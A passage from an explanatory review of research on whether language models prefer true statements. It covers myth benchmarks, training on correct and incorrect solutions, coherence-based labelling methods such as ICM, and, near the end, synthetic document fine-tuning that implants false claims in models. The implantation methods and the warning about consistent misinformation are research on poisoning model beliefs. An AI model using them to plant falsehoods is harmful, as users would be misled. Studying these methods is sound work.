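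Tests on other sets of myths give mixed results. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that people were more likely than models to believe myths from a well-known list, which includes the claims that people are either left-brained or right-brained and that handwriting reveals personality. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found the reverse for myths about autism, with models responding incorrectly 44.8 per cent of the time and people 36.2 per cent. People had the clearest advantage on statements about the social, emotional and educational capacities of autistic people. For example, only 15 per cent of the human participants accepted the claim that autistic people have no empathy.

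The autism paper suggests that models reject obvious fallacies that are well documented in their training text but have more trouble with nuance. We would expect this if models rely on published refutations, which are plentiful for the left-brain myth and rarer for finer points about autism. How well people do in such comparisons depends heavily on who takes part, so the two results do not show whether models are more or less likely to accept falsehoods than people in general.

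### How a myth and its refutation compete

Popular false beliefs usually attract people who refute them. The paper on psychological myths points out that a model trained on the internet would probably encounter both the myths and the texts that debunk them. TruthfulQA relies on such texts, since each of its questions comes with a source, such as a Wikipedia page, that supports the reference answers. A model that only imitates its training text can therefore repeat either the myth or the refutation, depending on what makes one more likely than the other.

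Krestnikov's review of earlier work cites experiments in which models answered questions about a fact more accurately when more training documents supported it. The number of sentences that state a claim is not all that matters, though, because an article that debunks a myth usually has to state it first. A good predictor will learn that a claim introduced by "It is a common misconception that" is likely to be false.

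The wording of a question matters because it gives clues about who is likely to be speaking. For an ideal imitator, the probability of a myth is an average over kinds of speaker:

P(myth | wording) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | wording) × P(myth | speaker).

Suppose general writers produce 90 per cent of the text about some remedy and repeat a myth about it 70 per cent of the time. Doctors produce the other 10 per cent and repeat the myth 5 per cent of the time. With no clue about the speaker, the imitator gives the myth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 5 = 63.5 per cent of the time. If the question is put in clinical terms that doctors use twenty times as often as general writers do, the probability that a doctor is writing rises from 10 to about 69 per cent, and the probability of the myth falls to about 25 per cent. Close to temperature zero, this rewording would switch the answer from almost always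 wrong to almost always right.

In the 2021 experiments, instructions that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful made it more truthful, but different prompts made no significant difference to the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The instructions seem to have led the model to imitate a cautious speaker more than a knowledgeable one.

A model can favour reliable speakers only if it has learned to tell them from unreliable ones, and the training text doesn't label them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, describes one way it could learn this from prediction alone. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that has just claimed that bats are blind is more likely than an encyclopedia to say next that lightning never strikes twice. A model that tracks whether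 the passage has been accurate so far can predict the next claim better, which lowers its loss. Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer model in which this pressure caused the model to separate true and false statements internally.

Learning to imitate text still doesn't teach the model to favor the accurate passage, because it also has to predict the inaccurate one. Fine-tuning can teach it to do so. In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, Evans (2024) suggests that a fine-tuned model which answers immediately draws on many human answers at once, giving more weight to those that are relevant and that resemble the sources which led to truthful answers during fine-tuning. Evans presents this as a set of quick takes without new experiments, and acknowledges that a simple weighted vote is an incomplete description, since models can solve elementary arithmetic problems that nobody has written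 down.

This weighting helps little when the experts share the mistake, and Evans expects such aggregation to fail on subjects where nearly all human answers are poor. It may also fail when a false claim has spread to reference works, because the claim then appears in the same careful style as the true claims around it.

### Training on correct and incorrect solutions

In ordinary text, true and false statements also differ in style, frequency and the reputation of their sources. To test whether prediction favours correct answers without these differences, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The problems covered multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, and a computer algebra program checked the solutions. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution,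 written in the same style.

In one problem, the model must expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one set of training texts, the incorrect solutions contained a random slip at some step, which might lead to an answer such as 2x + 11. In another set, the incorrect solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. This rule changes the example's answer to 2x + 5 and causes the same error in every similar problem.

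Because pairwise comparisons exaggerate the preference for truth when errors are scattered, Krestnikov adds up the probability of every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced. The measure is

probability of the correct answer / (probability of the correct answer + total probability of the wrong answers).

Half of the solutions are correct, so a model that only matches frequencies scores 50 per cent. A higher score means the model gives the correct answer more often than it appears in the text.

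With random errors, models of 86 million weights scored 59.0 per cent. Krestnikov found a similar 59.4 per cent with a second set of texts, in which each solution was either right or wrong and problems did not come in matched pairs. Pairwise comparison on the main set gave 77.6 per cent, so most of the apparent preference came from the way the errors were divided.

A model that has not mastered the mathematics spreads probability over many different wrong answers, so the smaller models' scores of below 50 per cent in the main experiment do not mean that they preferred errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million weights scored only about 64 per cent after training on only correct solutions, when it should have scored close to 100.

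The correct answer had no advantage over answers that followed the consistent false rules. On the second set of texts, the score was 50.1 per cent for the model with 86 million weights. It was slightly lower on the main set, largely because the false answers were a little shorter and models tend to give shorter strings higher probabilities. The correct answer did score 55.6 per cent against one false rule, which was built differently for another experiment, but Krestnikov does not know which property of that rule made the difference.

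The type of error also affected the models' answers. When models with 86 million weights always chose the likeliest next character, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of new problems, while those trained with consistent errors solved 35.5 per cent. Some of that gap may come from vote-splitting among the random errors, but a reader who sees only the final answer benefits either way.

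The models strongly favoured a consistent error once it was in the majority. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rules, the smallest models preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of comparisons, and when 80 per cent did, they preferred it in 90 per cent. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one false answer. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-weight model still gave the correct answer a share of about 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent it would have given by matching frequencies.

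### Errors that follow a pattern the model can learn

Unlike a single false rule, random errors are numerous, and the model cannot predict which will come next. To separate these two properties, Krestnikov trained larger models on multiplication problems in which the wrong answer was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts. In one version, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which amount to add. A model could learn that pattern even though the wrong answers varied. In another version, the amount depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the pattern.

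| How the training text chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share, 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a rule too hard for the models to learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit of the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers in the text | 97.2% | 99.0% |

The second row shows that the correct answer can gain even when errors are not truly random, as long as the model cannot predict them. When the pattern depended on two or three digits, it was harder to learn, and the correct answer's share at 474 million weights was about 49 per cent. This was between the results for the easiest pattern and for random choice.

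Although the total was only 43 per cent, the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the particular wrong answer that the false pattern called for. The correct answer had about 65 per cent of the probability shared by those two answers. The total fell below 50 because the models also gave probability to other wrong answers of the same type. Krestnikov could not determine from the saved results whether the models had moved towards the false pattern or had only become less sure of the right answer.

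### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The March 2026 version of the paper, titled *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, offered a broader theory. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text needs fewer bits to record. One correct rule explains many correct answers, whereas each random error needs its own exception. Krestnikov therefore proposed that models favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, and so favour the correct answers when the errors are too irregular to summarise.

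The main support came from experiments with several false rules at once. The correct answer won 46.6 per cent of pairwise comparisons with one false rule and 88.3 per cent with ten. But ten rules also split the wrong half of the text ten ways, so the increase doesn't establish that the preference for the correct answer grew as the false system became more complicated. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong answers, the correct answer's share fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent as the number of rules rose from one to ten.

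Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, and now treats compression as a possible interpretation that the experiments do not measure. The current version also drops the claim that models favour consistent errors over correct answers, because that result came from the difference in length. It no longer claims that the preference against random errors appears in models of every size.

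### From small arithmetic models to large language models

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than the ones in these experiments. The finding that models learn a consistent error is still likely to apply in part to larger models, because pretraining loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its training text. A larger network can match those frequencies more closely, but training does not reward it for departing from them.

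The same reasoning makes the advantage over random errors less secure. A perfect predictor would give the random errors half of the probability in total, so the extra points for the correct answer come from imperfect learning. The advantage stayed between about five and seven points as the models grew from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. But an older type of network with 413 million weights showed almost no advantage, so the design of the network may matter as well as its size.

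There is less evidence from ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs with false ones, using the same substitute each time, and trained models on equal numbers of true and altered paragraphs. The models rated the true paragraph higher in only 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, so they did not filter out the consistent substitutions. There was no reliable way to repeat the test with random substitutions, because thousands of wrong names could fill each gap and nearly any model would rate the true name above a single alternative.

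Real misconceptions also come with clues that they are false, which these experiments deliberately removed. The false solutions had no gossipy style, disreputable author or article refuting them. A large model has such clues for most popular myths, which helps explain how it can do well on TruthfulQA without any built-in preference for truth.

The false rules also rarely had to agree with anything outside their own type of problem. By contrast, someone who believes that bats are blind will eventually read about a bat finding fruit by sight. Krestnikov tried adding steps that checked a solution against another area of mathematics, which a consistent false rule could not easily pass. In the smallest models, this raised the share of pairwise comparisons that the correct answer won from 47.2 to 70.9 per cent. Krestnikov has not yet repeated this test with the stricter measure, so some of the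 gain may again come from errors that split the vote.

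## Finding false statements by checking them against each other

Someone who believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice can discover the mistake by reading that lightning hits some tall towers many times a year, because the two claims cannot both be true. The third premise of the argument from repetition says that correcting a falsehood requires a standard independent of the sources. Agreement among statements is the closest a model can get to such a standard using only its training text, and several research groups have tried to use it.

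### Consistent authors and an inconsistent model

A model can contradict itself even if none of its sources does. Suppose three people rank three women from tallest to shortest. The first person's order is Ana, Bea, Cleo; the second's is Bea, Cleo, Ana; and the third's is Cleo, Ana, Bea. Two of the three people then say that Ana is taller than Bea, two say that Bea is taller than Cleo, and two say that Cleo is taller than Ana. A program that gives the majority answer to each question contradicts itself, although each person's ranking is consistent. Theorists of voting call this a discursive dilemma.

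In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) proposed that language models contradict themselves partly for this reason. They found one model that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. To test the explanation, they simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some or all of 200 objects and wrote about it in an artificial language with only two relations, much like "taller than" and "shorter than". The researchers then trained a new language model on each society's texts.

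A model's confidence in a sentence roughly followed the share of authors who agreed with it, as long as most of them had an opinion they could express. Some models broke as many as one in five of the rules the researchers checked, such as the rule that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Models tended to break more rules when a vote among their authors also broke more.

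Betz and Richardson then trained each model on its own writing. At each step, the model continued sentences that it rated as probably true. The authors' texts had often drawn conclusions from earlier sentences, so the model's continuations did too. The model had given some of these conclusions a low probability, and training on them raised that probability. In one group of societies, the share of broken rules fell from about 15 per cent to under 4 per cent. Further training on the authors' own texts brought no comparable improvement.

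The simulated objects had no true order, so the experiment measured only consistency. In the tennis example, dropping any one of the three majority answers removes the contradiction, but only the players' heights determine which answer is wrong. When statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but a model needs further evidence to find out which.

### Judging a claim by its consequences

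Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used the model's own probabilities as that further evidence. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. The researchers' method starts with a statement, which the model itself can supply, and has the model write other statements that the first one implies or contradicts. The model then estimates separately how likely each statement is to be true. A program goes through every consistent way of marking the statements true or false, multiplies the matching probabilities for each, and chooses the most probable marking. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

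Suppose a model gives "bats are blind" a 60 per cent chance of being true. It then generates a consequence, that a bat cannot see a fruit in front of it, and a contradicting statement, that bats have working eyes. It gives these 30 and 80 per cent. If bats are blind, the consequence must be true and the contradicting statement false, so the probabilities multiply to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If bats are not blind, each of the other two statements can take its more probable value, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. Because the second product is larger, the program marks the myth as false, even though the model gave it a 60 per cent chance when judging it alone.

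The method can reject a true claim in the same way. If the model assigns the claim a probability of 60 per cent but assigns only 40 per cent to each of four real consequences, the product is about 0.015 for marking them all true and 0.052 for marking them all false. The method works only if the model's probabilities are more accurate for a claim's consequences than for the claim itself.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on a collection of claims about people, places and things. Given only a few examples, the model classified 71.7 per cent of the claims correctly. After training on 586 statements that it had written and checked itself, it reached 83.5 per cent. With similar training but no consistency check, it reached 77.5 per cent.

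However, training only on the starting statements that the model itself rated as likely, without any of their consequences, reached 80.0 per cent. A harder test used pairs of similar claims, only one of them true, such as that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The original model called both claims true in 34 per cent of the pairs. The full method reduced this to 19 per cent, and training on the starting statements alone reduced it to 20 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from reinforcing what the model already rated as likely, which is more like lowering the temperature than like reasoning.

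The paper also proves that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question if the related answers the model generates are usually correct, and if seeing a correct related answer makes a correct answer to the question sufficiently more likely. The first condition may fail for popular myths, because a myth can be what a model is most likely to write.

Researchers can also declare the starting statement true, so that the method only works out its consequences. Akyürek and colleagues did this to update models, using a standard test in which the new "facts" are deliberately false. For example, if country music originated in the United Kingdom, then country music and the steam train come from the same country. After ten such changes, a model updated with the best version of the method answered 42 per cent of questions about the consequences as if the changes were true, compared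 with less than 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the changes. They warn that people could use the technique to make a model produce consistent misinformation.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

A claim about lightning may fit well with its few immediate consequences and badly with hundreds of other claims. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for agreement across a whole collection of claims at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each claim a label, True or False, without using any labels from people. It prefers sets of labels in which a base model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

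*U* = α × (sum over claims of log *P*(label | claim, all the other labelled claims)) − contradictions.

The researchers compute each probability by showing the base model the other claims with their labels, then the claim in question, and reading off the probability of its label. Two labels count as a contradiction if they break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same question as true when only one can be. The number α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions, and Wen and colleagues started with α at 50.

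The following table applies the formula to five claims, the first of which is a myth. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Each is the probability of a label given the other four in its column.

| Claim | Accurate labels | Myth accepted | Myth defended | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning never strikes the same place twice | False, 0.95 | True, 0.6 | True, 0.9 | True, 0.5 |
| Lightning can strike the same place twice | True, 0.95 | False, 0.6 | False, 0.9 | True, 0.9 |
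| Lightning hits some tall towers many times a year | True, 0.9 | True, 0.3 | False, 0.7 | True, 0.95 |
| Thunder is the sound of lightning | True, 0.95 | True, 0.95 | True, 0.95 | True, 0.95 |
| Lightning is colder than the air around it | False, 0.9 | False, 0.9 | False, 0.9 | True, 0.4 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.36 | −2.38 | −0.72 | −1.82 |
| Contradictions (each pair counts twice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
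| Score with α = 50 | −18 | −119 | −36 | −93 |

The accurate labels get the best score. Accepting both the myth and the claim about towers gets the worst. That combination breaks no explicit rule, because the rule compares only answers to the same question. But someone who says that lightning never strikes twice is unlikely to say that it hits towers many times a year, so the label accepting the tower claim gets a probability of only 0.3. Wen and colleagues think that predictability enforces many such connections that simple logical rules would miss.

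Labelling every statement true also scores better than accepting the myth, even though the labels then contradict each other. With α at 50, the penalty of 2 lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.04 in the sum of logarithms would. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in place, so their program also takes contradictory pairs, tries every consistent combination of labels for each, and keeps the one with the highest score.

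Real collections contain thousands of claims, which makes it impossible to score every set of labels. ICM searches among them as follows:

1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Repair any contradictions that this creates.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change with a probability that shrinks as the drop gets larger and as the search goes on.
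5. Return to step 2.

The outcome can depend on where the search starts. Suppose it starts with correct labels for the claims about thunder and temperature. With the numbers in the table, it then labels the towers claim and the second lightning claim true and the myth false. But if it also starts with a random "True" on the myth and labels the other two lightning claims before returning to the myth, it labels both of them false. Labeling the myth true is then consistent with the other labels, and no change to a single label would make the set more probable, so the search stays at the set called "Myth defended".

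A larger collection of claims gives more chances to correct a wrong label, because each label can be checked against many others. When Wen and colleagues made every starting label wrong in a test on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter model, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

### How well the labels matched the truth

For TruthfulQA, ICM labelled 2,560 proposed answers to the benchmark's questions, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on those labels. The resulting model judged 90.9 per cent of new answers correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the correct labels. Without examples or fine-tuning, the base model judged only about 60 per cent correctly. Fine-tuning on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model trained with a great deal of human feedback, gave 81.9 per cent.

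Wen and colleagues write that they suspected a mistake because the results seemed too good to be true. They reran the experiment from a file without the correct labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code. The method also worked for guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that people do badly. Human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, and models using ICM's labels were right about 80 per cent, about the same as with correct labels.

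At least on TruthfulQA, the method may be detecting something other than truth. The benchmark's true answers are so often denials that a set of labels marking denials as true is easy to predict and breaks few rules. This pattern alone is unlikely to explain a score of 90.9 per cent, but it may have helped the search start towards the correct labels.

The model may also have seen the questions and answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues are less worried about this because the base model did so poorly without further training. But the low starting score doesn't rule this out, because a model could have stored the published answers and still failed to use them until training made the task clear.

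Another experiment suggests that the remaining errors followed a pattern. The researchers took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on ICM's labels still did better than models trained on these. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels agree more closely with the model's own concept of correctness. If so, ICM's mistakes are hard to find by cross-checking, because they are consistent with the other labels.

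To test the limits of ICM, Wen and colleagues built a task it should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun. ICM can bring out a distinction that is already prominent in the model, so its success at separating true statements from false ones depends on that distinction being prominent.

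Checking statements against each other may not require a search as elaborate as ICM's. To learn which parts of ICM matter, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared simpler methods against training on correct labels in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. In one method, bootstrapping, a model labels some claims, then labels them again using its first labels as examples. The resulting labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less computation to produce.

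### How a coherent minority can win

The votes described earlier treat each question separately. A theory by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explains how judging answers together can give a different result. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

coherence = sum over answers of log₂ *P*(this answer | the answers before it).

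ICM is similar, but it predicts each answer from all the others instead of only from those before it. Coherence with its sign reversed is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down, so answers that follow from a few common principles score well. This preference for short descriptions comes from a separate search after pretraining, unlike in Krestnikov's earlier proposal.

In their example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70 per cent split equally among four combinations, with mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries, so each combination has 17.5 per cent. If people vote on burgers and fries separately, mayonnaise loses both votes, with 30 per cent against 35 for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, with a coherence of −1.74 against −2.51 for each of the others.

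A search for the most coherent set of answers could select those of people who reject popular myths, even if they are a minority on every question, because their answers are consistent with each other. It could select the answers of a conspiracy theory's followers for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model already contains a great deal of accurate information, so a theory that conflicts with it gets a low score. They say the method requires the true set of answers to be more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. Meeting that condition doesn't guarantee that the search will find the true set, because another set could be more coherent still. The paper leaves open whether the information in the model is enough to single out the truth.

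The paper's main theorem applies when some correct labels are available and coherence helps to choose among the sets of answers that fit them. In that setting, using a pretrained model to measure coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee within a certain family of methods. The theorem does not show that the most coherent answers are true when there are no correct labels.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that lies fit badly with other statements. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion weights. This model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when it processed each solution alone. The researchers also measured how much more probable the solutions to several related problems became when the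 model processed them together, and this increase was larger for the honest solutions. The small model could hardly have solved the problems itself, so comparing the solutions provided information that no single solution did. However, GPT-5 wrote the false solutions on request, and people's sincere errors may not stand out in the same way.

In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. The program repeatedly replaced answers with new ones that fitted the rest. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the emotional style, and one about photosynthesis contained the phrase "sacred invitation". The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly. The answers had become more coherent in tone, which has nothing to do with whether they are correct.

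### When something else is more prominent than truth

On TruthfulQA, truth may be the most obvious way to divide the answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests in which other features could also divide the answers. It does not test ICM, but it does test bootstrapping, a related method that takes less compute, and several truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It also tests whether probes trained on easy comparisons of numbers carry over to harder questions.

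One test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a professor thought the answer was a certain number, chosen at random from the two solutions' answers, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense usually changed them by less than 2. Agreement with an authority seems to be a more prominent feature to the model than punctuation or tense.

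A second collection contained political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each had a label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the model was asked whether a statement was left-wing, the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. Nearly all of them did the same when the model was asked whether a statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were some that combined many probes.

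Comments from a news site produced a similar result. When the researchers asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Bootstrapping was the exception in this test, so the wording of a question can sometimes direct a method to the right feature.

These failures follow from how the methods work. If a model can easily tell left-wing from right-wing statements, then marking one side true and the other false produces labels that predict each other very well and need not contradict each other. A high coherence score therefore can't show whether the method has found the truth or only the political divide.

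Most tests also use about as many false statements as true ones, but anyone checking a reference work would expect few errors. Canavan and colleagues tested this problem on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded malicious software. They measured how often each method rated a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 75 per cent. A probe trained only on the easy number comparisons scored 87 per cent with a 70-billion-weight model, but 67 per cent with a smaller one.

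The results on mathematics were less uniform. Some probes did worse when all the solutions in their training set were correct, but did at least as well as usual when all of them were incorrect. The researchers had not expected this, because a probe trained only on incorrect solutions should have nothing to compare them with.

Some statements have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, such as how a country should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. But the methods that used no correct labels for these statements gave the value judgments scores about as extreme as those they gave the solutions, even when their scores for the solutions were accurate.

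Combining many probes, or adding some easy questions with known answers, sometimes helped but did not reliably solve any of the three problems. The tests are limited, since they used an artificial mixture of arithmetic and politics and, unlike the ICM experiments, did not fine-tune the model. But in real use, nobody has the correct labels that revealed these failures, so someone using such a method to look for unknown errors could get a confident list of left-wing statements with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

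### The complete and consistent fiction

Philosophers have long dealt with a version of this problem. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, and that no belief is an unquestionable foundation. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and sociologist, compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others, and can never bring the ship into dry dock to start afresh.

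Moritz Schlick, who led the group of Vienna philosophers that included Neurath, objected in 1934 that a fairy tale can be as free of contradictions as a work of history. If coherence were the test of truth, we would have to accept both. A novelist could make every date, journey and family tree agree, and checking the pages against each other would never show that the story was invented.

The labelling methods face a simple form of this objection. Swapping True and False throughout a set of labels leaves the statements divided in the same way, so probes that use no labels can find the dividing line but not which side is true. Identifying the true side takes information other than coherence. In their experiments, Canavan and colleagues chose the side that agreed better with the correct labels, while ICM relies on what the base model learned about the words "true" and "false" from human text.

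Coherentists reply that a person's beliefs, unlike a made-up story, include observations, which keep arriving whether or not they fit the rest. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that a system of beliefs must give weight to those that arise spontaneously, for instance from looking at something, and that coherence counts in its favour only if the system stays coherent as more of them come in. A fiction would soon conflict with what its believers saw. BonJour later abandoned coherentism, but the reply is right that the novel lacks a continuing supply of observations.

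Another defence compares beliefs to witnesses, as the philosopher C. I. Lewis did in 1946. Agreement between independent witnesses can be good evidence even when each witness is unreliable. Suppose one of 100 people committed a theft, and each witness has a 10 per cent chance of naming the thief and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If two independent witnesses name the same person, the chance that they are right is 55 per cent, because two wrong witnesses would rarely name the same person. If three agree, the chance is 93 per cent.

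The calculation works only if the witnesses are independent and somewhat reliable to begin with. If the second witness merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 10 per cent. If each witness names a person at random, it stays at 1 per cent however many agree. Voting removes scattered errors under similar conditions, but coherence can also be checked between statements that answer different questions. A report about towers, for example, can count against a saying about lightning. A false belief that millions of people share may therefore still conflict with something they or others have recorded.

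Qiu and colleagues write that special relativity arose from such a conflict, between the fixed speed of light and the accepted behaviour of fast-moving objects. Physicists could find this conflict using observations they already had. A model trained on text also has recorded observations, and these can be evidence against a false claim if the people who made them were not relying on it.

But checking statements against each other adds no new observations. If the quarry's accounts had burned before anyone copied them, the wrong date on the church plaque could be consistent with everything else in the training text.

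## Whether reasoning dislodges a false belief learned in training

Having a model reason step by step before it answers is a simpler way to find contradictions than searching thousands of claims for the most coherent set of labels. While reasoning, the model may recall a fact that conflicts with its first answer and then change that answer. To test whether this happens, researchers need a falsehood they know the model has learned, so several groups have deliberately trained false claims into models.

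### Reciting a falsehood and absorbing it

A model has absorbed a falsehood, rather than just learned to recite it, if the claim affects its output beyond its answers to direct questions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures this "belief depth" by checking whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for ordinary truths. "Belief" here means a pattern of behaviour and internal activity, whether or not a model believes things as people do.

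A model can learn to repeat a falsehood almost perfectly but seldom apply it when answering related questions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models then rated the false capital as more likely than the true one 96 to 100 per cent of the time. They also had each model play a guessing game with eight city names. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was one of four listed cities, and a fixed rule picked the city that best fitted the answers. The rule picked the false capital in only 3 to 21 per cent of games. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, rated the false capital as more likely in nearly every direct test, but the rule picked the true capital in 96 per cent of its games.

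The smallest model also sometimes chose the false capital in games even where it favoured the true one in direct tests. When trained on half as many false statements, it still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed the choice from the true capital to the false one.

In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report a similar gap from their work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their models recalled an implanted claim when asked about it, but often reasoned and acted in other tasks as if they had never learned it. Training on documents about situations closer to the task helped.

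### Twenty-four implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted claims with a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. It starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including reasons for the claim and some of its consequences. A language model then writes and revises many kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta, to predict the text, much as in pretraining.

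They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time, in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane | More specialised knowledge that contradicts it |
| Recent event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real result |
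| Event after the training data end | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing that contradicts it |

One blatantly false claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C). The documents also recommended frozen butter and boiling water.

For comparison, the researchers tried to implant the same claims in two other ways. One was a system prompt, which is instructions given to the model before a conversation begins. They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective. The other was direct editing, which changes selected weights so that, for example, the model links the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F.

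### Using the claim in other tasks

To see whether a model used the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write software for a smart oven and to describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries. They also asked it to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long an oven lasts at its usual temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. In one published sample, the document-trained model based its maintenance estimate on ovens running at 450°F.

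Across the 24 false claims, document training and prompting both led models to use the claims in related tasks, but much less reliably when the claim was blatantly false and the task was practical, such as coding. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one detail but not what followed from it.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model gave false answers to direct questions about as often as before, but it used the false claim much less when answering indirectly related questions. The bare statements in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment may have had little effect on the guessing game because they also lacked variety.

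### Challenging the claim

The researchers then told the models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false, and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. The models trained on documents gave only slightly fewer false answers than before. Models that had received the false claim in a prompt abandoned it much more often.

Asking a model to find the errors in a text that contained the claim worked better, but mainly for blatant claims such as the cake temperature. The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity still had the knowledge to identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, but it used the law to solve physics problems.

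In another test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against each false claim over four turns of conversation. The document-trained models kept most of their claims and often defended them with details from the documents. Pointing out that a claim conflicted with another known fact didn't help much either, because the models tended to reply that the matter required a more nuanced understanding.

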